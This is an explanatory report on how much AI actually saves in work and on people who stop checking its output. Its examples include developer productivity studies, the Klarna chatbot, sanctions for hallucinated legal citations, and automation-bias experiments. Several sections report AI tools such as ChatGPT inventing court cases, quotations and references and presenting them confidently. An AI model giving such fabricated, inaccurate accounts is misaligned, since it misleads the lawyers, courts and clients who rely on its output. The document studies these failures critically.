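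METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%, but both estimates are so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks to avoid doing so. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. The trial therefore probably missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved.

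The original trial had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant writes that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. He also thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

Developers who refuse to give up a tool clearly value it, but their refusal doesn't show how much time it saves them or what the extra work is worth. Some told METR that they had started choosing kinds of tasks that suited the AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about gains in speed and in the value of the work, and warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

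### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), published in the Harvard Business Review, reports a separate experiment on how AI affects executives' own forecasts. The researchers showed about 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then discussed the question with colleagues. The other half consulted ChatGPT and, according to Dataconomy (2025), were told not to talk to anyone. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

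The executives who used ChatGPT raised their price forecasts by about $5 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. The ChatGPT users also became more overconfident. For example, more of them forecast the price to the decimal place, which nobody can justify a month ahead. Their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, while the other group's forecasts improved.

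The result on accuracy is the weakest of these because it concerns a single volatile share. If Nvidia had risen more sharply, the optimists' forecasts would have been the more accurate ones. The changes in optimism and confidence don't depend on what the share did next. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it's unclear how much of those changes ChatGPT caused.

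A plausible explanation for ChatGPT's optimism is that it extrapolated Nvidia's long rise. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models asked to forecast share returns tend to extrapolate trends, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their stated ranges were too narrow.

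Participants in the experiment didn't estimate the gain from AI, but it is still relevant to a manager who asks a chatbot how much a new system will save. She could end up with a higher estimate and more confidence in it, when a sceptical colleague might have lowered both.

### A company that demanded twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds those changes to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

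The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month. The order itself made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more.

Other changes at the company may have caused some of this increase, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output with that developer's own earlier record and with other developers' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

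The gain doesn't seem to come from engineers splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But these figures don't measure what the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

The cost of the tools rose much faster than output. Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, went from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. But if a developer costs the company $10,000 a month, $856 is less than 9% of that. A 10% gain in useful work would cover it, so the company could easily have gained more than it spent even if useful work came nowhere near doubling.

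A less visible drawback was that human review did not keep up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so roughly nine times as many went without human review as before. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Part of the speed-up therefore came from checking less. In the rule for one delegated decision, this raises the saving but may lower the catch rate, and a manager who counts only merged pull requests sees the saving but not any drop in the catch rate. The share of changes that the engineers had to reverse stayed flat, so there is no sign so far of a sudden drop in quality. That share would not include faults nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

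He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company they studied was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on spending and had many new projects. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance. A bank that runs thirty-year-old software and expects AI to double its output would probably be disappointed.

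### More code and few more releases

Merged code still needs work before it becomes a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared the two at each stage of production. The table gives the increases about half a year after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and for interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer.

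| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

For developers who also used autonomous agents, which work on a task alone until it is done, the combined effect was 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

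Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing the code, deciding whether it belongs in the product and preparing the release. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, 10% more output at one stage leads to about 7.5% more at the next, so after five steps, 10% more code leads to about 2.4% more releases. Large increases shrink by an even greater proportion, because extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed to release it. They call the model highly stylised, but it shows how that effort can limit the gains from faster coding.

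The gain shrinks again when the product reaches its users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces and found that total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, which can be worth a lot with only twenty users.

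*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised developers' output by only 3.6%. The share of code written by AI, which AI companies like to publish about themselves, is therefore a poor guide to how much a company gains.

### More agents and the same effect on earnings

Surveys cover far more industries than these studies, but they rely on what people say about their own companies. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were using AI agents at scale in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 37% reported that AI had any positive effect on their organisation's earnings before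 interest and taxes, about the same as the year before.

Yet 80% of those who used AI at work said it made them more productive. METR's trial is a reason to distrust such answers, but they could be right. An employee who finishes a report an hour early has become more productive, but the company gains nothing unless she spends the hour on work it can sell or would otherwise have paid for.

Gains could have grown even though the share of respondents reporting them stayed at 37%. But the share who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its value significant also stayed at about 6%. Large investments often take years to pay off, so some of these companies may need more time. McKinsey sells advice on how to turn AI into profit, so it benefits from a gap between AI use and earnings. But it would be unlikely to invent a flat result if it wanted to promote enthusiasm for AI.

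In 2025, 32% of the survey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The same pattern appeared among the 552 people who answered in both years. Some companies may have kept staff they no longer needed, so the forecasts could have overestimated dismissals without overestimating what AI can do. Respondents have not become more cautious, as 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year.

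Executives may also be less aware of AI's bad effects on their staff. Among mid-level managers and employees without managerial duties, 47% reported at least one bad effect from using AI, such as more stress, mental fatigue or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. People who choose AI systems will tend to overestimate the gain if they have a better experience with them than the people who must use them, even when they judge their own experience correctly.

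### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced a large saving from using AI in customer service and later reversed part of that change. In February 2024 it said that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to its profit that year. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11.

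The number of conversations was a count of completed work, but the $40 million was a forecast. Divided among 700 agents, it comes to about $57,000 each, which seems high for customer service that a company can outsource to cheaper countries. The forecast may have included other benefits, such as customers buying more because they got quick answers.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to work from home answering customers, so that anyone who wanted to could speak to a human.

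Klarna says it brought in the new staff to offer better service where a person was needed, not because it was giving up on AI. By its account, the assistant continued to handle most enquiries. In November 2025 the company reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved it $60 million.

If these figures are right, Klarna seems to have underestimated how much the change would reduce quality, but it didn't overestimate what the assistant could do. When a customer gives up on a chatbot and stops using the company, the lost revenue doesn't appear in the customer service budget, so the department's saving can be accurate while the company's gain is smaller. Klarna also had a reason to publicise the saving early, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025.

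### How people can underestimate AI and overestimate the profit

There is also good evidence of large gains. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which programmers built a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with an early AI assistant were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this task was small, self-contained and probably similar to much of the AI's training material. Many ordinary office tasks are like that too.

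The technology has also improved faster than researchers can study it. The order to double output at the software company came in June 2025, the last month of METR's original trial. METR's result would have made the target look absurd, but the company reached it ten months later, at least by its own measure. A manager who overestimates the gain from today's AI may be right by the time her project is running.

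AI experts have often underestimated what AI can do. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave an average probability of 8.6%, and the strong forecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute reports that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent test results.

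These forecasts are about what AI can do, while the experts who predicted a 38% or 39% cut in METR's trial were forecasting how much time it would save. A person can underestimate AI's capability and still overestimate the gains from using it. Suppose a software team needs 100 hours for a new feature: 30 to write the code, 20 to review it, and 50 to decide what to build and try it out with customers. The manager expects AI to write code three times as fast and assumes that the team will deliver three times as many features. If the AI actually writes code ten times as fast, the coding takes three hours and the whole feature takes 73, so the team delivers 37% more features. The manager expected a 200% increase, more than five times the actual one, even though the AI was more than three times as fast as she had predicted.

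To profit, a company also needs customers who want 37% more features and will pay for them. If competitors use the same AI, they can offer as many features, and customers may get the benefit through lower prices. A company that doesn't need more features can save money only by employing fewer people or paying them for fewer hours, and the McKinsey survey suggests that this happens less often than managers expect.

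A manager who is disappointed by the 37% has a strong reason to give the AI more authority. Even an AI that wrote code instantly would save her only three more hours per feature. Dropping the human review would save 20 hours, and the team would then deliver 89% more than it did at the start.

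## Lawyers, consultants and judges who did not check AI output

Lawyers can also save hours by skipping human review, although a lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for everything in it. An AI system can draft a legal argument within minutes, but it sometimes cites a case, paper or quotation that does not exist. Anyone with a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two, so these fabricated citations are among the easiest AI errors to catch. They are also well documented, because judges explain in writing what went wrong and who should have noticed.

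### The brief against Avianca

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first of these cases to become widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT for cases that would help Mata, and several of those it supplied did not exist. In March 2023, a colleague signed the resulting brief without reading the cases it cited.

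Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the cases, according to the law firm Proskauer. When the court ordered copies, Mata's lawyers submitted the text of supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The lawyer who had done the research later said he had thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. His order, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023), also required them to send a letter to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision, with the decision enclosed. *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (Ambrogi, 2023) reports Castel's view that the lawyers might have escaped punishment if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca questioned the citations.

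The lawyer who used ChatGPT had in effect assumed that its error rate was zero. Under the rule for one delegated decision, the catch rate doesn't matter if there are no errors, so checking would have seemed a waste of time. The colleague who signed off should have caught the mistake but relied on him, so nobody looked up the cases until the other side did.

### The Oregon winery case

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiff's side filed three briefs over five months that contained 15 fabricated cases and eight fabricated quotations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) gives these figures in its summary of the federal court's December 2025 order.

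After the fabrications came to light, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up rather than a correction, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. Nobody on the plaintiff's side gave the court a satisfactory explanation, and Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke dismissed her claims without a trial. He called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal.

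The lawyers had to pay $110,204.38, of which about $15,000 was fines and the rest went towards the other side's legal fees. That is about $4,800 for each fabricated case or quotation, far more than it would have cost to look them up. In October 2026 it was still the largest penalty among the American cases in the best-known database of such incidents, according to Vaquill AI.

Part of the bill went to a lawyer who had not written the briefs. The plaintiff's main lawyer came from another state, so he needed a local lawyer to join the case. Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court* reports that the local lawyer argued he had taken no part in the briefs and hadn't known that the court's rules required him to review them. Law360's *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky et al* reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered him to pay about $14,000 because he had "failed to meaningfully participate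 in the case".

A federal judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026, finding that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities but imposing sanctions of $3,000 on only two of them. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that the third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Aghion and Tirole expect a superior to approve what she hasn't investigated under certain conditions, including urgency. Sparing the local lawyer may have been fair, but it gives local lawyers less reason to insist on seeing briefs earlier.

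### Policies, professional tools and repeated reviews

A court fined another Oregon lawyer $10,000 for citing cases that AI had made up, though he told the court that his office had a policy against using AI to draft legal documents or do research. According to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors occurred*, the office used AI to outline the arguments, and the staff then looked for supporting cases in Westlaw and Lexis, the two main professional databases. They found few, so they tried ordinary search engines, found what looked like legal analysis, and copied its citations into the brief.

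The staff apparently thought they were copying from a legitimate source, so a ban on AI research didn't help. They had trouble finding cases in Westlaw and Lexis, which should have made them suspicious of cases that turned up only elsewhere. A rule that somebody must open every cited case would have worked wherever the citation came from. Larger firms can have the same problem, and at least one has had a second incident after adopting an AI policy.

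A better tool reduces the risk but does not remove it. In *United States v. Farris*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw. Such products search a database of real cases before they answer. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that leading legal research tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in tests that Varun Magesh and colleagues published in 2025. Newer versions may do better. Even so, a lawyer who trusts a well-known brand may check its output less than one who uses a free chatbot, and could then file more errors with the better tool.

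In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case, a New York lawyer found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the court ordered him to explain, and his response contained another false citation. He then submitted another brief that also cited a fake case.

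Three reviews may be little better than one if they share the same weakness. If each catches 70% of fake cases, together they catch about 97% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still only 70% when they all miss the same ones. An AI that judges whether an argument reads well, without looking anything up, could approve the same fake case repeatedly.

In February 2026 Judge Katherine Failla entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She objected to his submitting cases without reading them, not to AI as such, and wrote that this would have broken the rules even on his own account of events.

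Opposing lawyers have a strong interest in finding each other's mistakes, but that protection can fail if both sides use AI output without checking it. In a Mississippi case in June 2026, the court sanctioned both sides.

### Consultants and a police officer

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte had to correct a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department had paid A$440,000 for it, according to press coverage quoted by Willison. The report reviewed the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from the court case that ended Robodebt.

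The department published the report without noticing the errors. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book she had not written. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte's advice may be sound even though some of its references were fake. But if the recommendations stand without those references, that suggests the references had little to do with them. The Oregon court objected when the lawyers in the winery case removed their fake authorities and kept the claims, though Deloitte at least made its correction openly. A client reads the references as a sign that the consultant has looked at the evidence. If the consultant hasn't, the client has to do that work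 itself, even though that is largely what it paid for.

Hale (2026) describes a similar embarrassment at KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors, in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*.

Some unchecked AI output contains nothing that a reader could look up. In an English assault case, a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. Victim statements are supposed to tell a court, in the victim's own terms, what a crime has done to them, and a judge has no reference source to check them against. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says that the officer lost frontline duties. The Court of Appeal wrote that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way,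 but it refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence.

### Judges who withdrew their own orders

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew decisions after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had ruled in a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company. His opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the results of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

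Both judges later explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. A clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both offices released the drafts before completing the usual review. The judges said they had since tightened their procedures.

A fake case can also reach a judge's order through a lawyer. American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order for them to sign. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order that relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, and the judge had signed it. Charlotin, a French legal researcher who keeps the database of such incidents, lists a Californian case from May 2026 under both "lawyer" and "judge"; the appeal court reversed the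 judgment in that case.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of a California insurance dispute, wrote in May 2025 that the authorities cited in a brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him. He looked them up to learn more and found that some did not exist. He admitted that he might otherwise have put the fake cases into his own order. He ordered the two law firms involved to pay about $31,000.

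### What a signature gives away

In all of these cases, people delegated research or drafting to an AI without giving it the right to act as a lawyer, consultant or judge, and several hid its part in the work. ChatGPT had no title in Mata's case, but it determined which authorities his lawyers cited to the court. NetDragon did almost the reverse with Tang Yu, advertising an AI chief executive that may have had little control.

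A lawyer who signs a brief without opening the cases it cites is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. She keeps the formal authority to delete any sentence, but the AI has real authority over the content. Mata's lawyer took a bigger risk than that superior, because ChatGPT produced a confident answer when it had found nothing.

A brief, however, only asks a court to do something, and the opponent can object or the judge can refuse. A judge's order is much closer to executive authority, since it takes effect when the judge issues it. Wingate's order stopped a state from enforcing its own law, at least for a few days. Even in that case, the AI may not have influenced the result, because a judge can decide a case himself and leave only the explanation to a clerk who uses Perplexity.

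These cases are good evidence that some professionals will approve AI work without reading it, even when checking is easy and the duty to check is clear, but they are weak evidence about whether the same people would knowingly let an AI decide. A law firm that did so would have to tell its clients and its insurer, and it could no longer present the result as its own work.

Checking is probably worse in ordinary organisations than in court. No opponent gains by finding a mistake in a company's purchase order, and an overpriced contract, unlike a fake case, can't be caught by finding that it is missing from a database. A judge who spots a fake case publishes the fact, while a company that discovers a bad AI decision can usually keep it quiet.

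### What the count can and cannot tell

Charlotin began his database in the spring of 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for the courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, but Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The database covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, as well as a few where the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Many entries record only a warning rather than a punishment. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill AI counted in October 2026, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers.

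A British collection has a similar mix. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), compiled by a barrister, provisionally classes 64 of its 100 entries as cases of people without a lawyer, 18 as cases of lawyers or their firms, and 18 as mixed or unclear. It includes suspected and disputed incidents, so not all 100 are proven AI errors.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many court documents people prepare with AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, makes a rough comparison by dividing about 40 million American cases since January 2023 by some 955 documented incidents, which gives one incident per 41,000 cases. But most of those cases probably involved no AI, and many ended without anyone filing a brief. If lawyers or litigants had relied on AI in only one case in a hundred, the rate in those cases would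 be one in 410. If courts had also noticed only a tenth of the incidents, it would be one in 41. Both adjustments are guesses, and nothing in the database shows whether they are too high or too low.

The rate of fake references is easier to estimate in science, where researchers can check a whole body of work rather than wait for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that authors had included 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. Journals and the websites that host early versions of papers caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would be possible in principle, and would show how many fake citations both the opponent and the judge had missed.

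The database offers some evidence of trends, but it needs careful interpretation. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by 12 October 2026. For all entries, Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes most of this decline to better AI models and tools.

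Some of the decline may disappear as he adds older cases. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November. At most 117 of these cases can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 must be older, and some of them may belong to the second or third quarter. The fall from 462 to 435 is only 27 cases. The fourth quarter looks like stronger evidence of a decline, since 117 cases in 54 days would come to about 200 over the full three months at the same rate, but it will also have the most cases still missing.

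A fall in fabricated cases would not mean that subtler errors had also fallen. Many entries already concern a real case that the filing misdescribed. Such an error takes much longer to find than an invented case, because somebody has to read the decision. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, courts will catch a smaller share of the errors.

### Why the penalties have not stopped it

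The number of known cases grew for at least two and a half years after *Mata*, although many people had expected publicity to solve the problem. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls that he had "naively assumed" the story would spread widely and deter lawyers from making the same mistake. Lee expected better technology to have made the problem insignificant by now.

One reason is that the usual penalty is small. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found fines in about 19% of incidents, and most of the 51 American fines were below $5,000. In Vaquill AI's later count, American lawyers who had to pay anything paid a median of $3,000, including awards of legal fees. Federal courts also may not impose a sanction beyond what is needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position, under a rule quoted in the *Mata v Avianca sanctions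 order* (2023).

Suppose that checking a brief properly takes three hours, which a lawyer values at $900. If she doesn't check, there is a 10% chance that it contains a fake case, and half of all fakes lead to a $3,000 fine. Her expected fine is 0.1 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $150, which isn't enough on its own to make checking worthwhile. The fine would have to be $18,000 to match the value of her time. With these invented numbers, even the $10,000 fine in Oregon would be too low.

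Most lawyers have more to lose than a fine. In May 2026 a court in Alabama barred a lawyer from practising before it for six months over four false quotations, according to Charlotin's database. *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that in November a Massachusetts judge refused to reverse sanctions that included removing a Californian lawyer from a case. A lawyer may also lose clients, who can find the judge's opinion by searching for her name. For somebody with a good reputation, these losses should far outweigh $900 of work.

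But even a severe penalty deters only people who think they might incur it. Mata's lawyer believed that ChatGPT could not invent a case, and the staff in the Oregon office believed that they had found real cases. If the lawyer in the example thinks that the chance of a fake is one in 10,000 instead of one in ten, her expected loss from a $1 million penalty is only $50. After several years of news coverage, most lawyers must know that AI invents cases, but they can still believe that their own tool doesn't or that they would notice.

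Courts also impose some of their harshest penalties for what a lawyer does after the error comes out. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline, but candour, delay and attempts to blame others often change the result. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeal court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. The next month, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers a total of $30,000 after they refused to explain their citations. Rewarding honesty makes sense because a prompt admission saves everyone time, but it also means that a lawyer who doesn't check can expect a light penalty if she is ready to apologise.

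People who represent themselves in court have no law licence to lose, and many have no help other than AI. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, points out that most people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer, and calls it "a scandal" that free or cheap AI tools have failed so many of them. In May 2026 an Ohio court fined one such litigant $100 for citing five fabricated cases. A larger fine might have been hard to collect, and would not have taught the litigant how to check a citation.

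Some judges have started to order checks on law firms' work. After lawyers filed fabricated material in *Lnu v. Blanche*, another federal appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended them from practising before it for six months and made their firm certify its filings for two years. A court in Tulsa imposed a financial penalty on a firm and ordered an audit of its internal collection of legal material. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring every lawyer to file a certificate about AI but decided against it. A certificate takes little effort, but a lawyer who signs briefs without reading them could do the same with a certificate. An audit takes more work and is harder to evade, because somebody other than the lawyer has to open the files.

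## Experiments on why people stop checking AI output

Psychologists were studying why people stop checking machines decades before lawyers began to use ChatGPT. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. But even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it, and operators who seldom run the plant by hand lose the skills they need in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most operator training.

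### How checking declines

Suppose a clerk spends three minutes checking each order an AI drafts. If the AI gets 2% of orders wrong, she comes across an error once every 50 orders on average, or every two and a half hours of checking. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, she comes across one every 25 hours.

After hundreds of checks that find nothing, she comes to believe checking is unnecessary and starts to skim. Because she no longer prepares orders herself, she also slowly forgets what a normal price looks like. When a wrong order arrives, she is less likely to look at it closely and less likely to recognise the problem if she does. She won't notice that she is getting worse at checking, because an error she misses looks to her like a correct order.

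Checking less can be the right decision for the company too. At $40 an hour, finding an error now takes $1,000 of her time. That is worth paying if an uncaught error costs $3,000 but not if it costs $800, although the work feels equally pointless to her in both cases.

Experiments support several of these steps. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for weapons. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. Making tools rarer, so that one image in a hundred contained one, was alone enough to raise the miss rate to 30%.

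Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation in 2010. They found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this happens to both experts and beginners. Practice didn't solve the problem, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

The best evidence that skill fades comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before they used AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the fall.

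### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Athey and colleagues predicted that people would work less hard as their AI improved. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematics. The applications used data from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each applicant was.

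Some recruiters worked without AI. The others got recommendations from an AI that was about 75%, about 85% or 100% accurate, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, and the table gives Dell'Acqua's estimates for the other 32.

| AI's own accuracy | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 75% |
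| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| 100% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them lazy. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker AI did better on a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but that result was only borderline significant.

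Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted all its recommendations. They must therefore have overruled more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Even the recruiters with the perfect AI ignored it about 15% of the time. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

Collins also criticises the instructions. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". These words, rather than the accuracy figures, may have changed how hard people worked. He expects the difference in time to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy. The evidence is too weak to justify buying a worse AI, but it does suggest that people adjust their effort to what they hear about a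 system.

The experiment with recruiters also shows a gap in the rule for one delegated decision. The rule counts the errors a reviewer catches but not the correct decisions she overturns. Suppose an AI gets 15 of 100 decisions wrong. A reviewer who fixes eight of those errors has a catch rate of 53%, but if she also overturns 19 correct decisions, 26 of the 100 end up wrong.

### Following a biased recommendation

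Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied racial bias in AI-assisted hiring, an error that is harder to see in a single decision. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The white and non-white candidates were equally qualified, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could set how strongly it favoured one group.

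Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured a group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the AI's preference matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, so they weren't just using the AI as an excuse for their own prejudices.

"Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in a statement quoted by HR Dive. But even when the AI's bias was most extreme, participants' choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations, HR Dive reports. In those cases, the AI recommended every white candidate and no others for high-status jobs, and did the reverse for low-status jobs.

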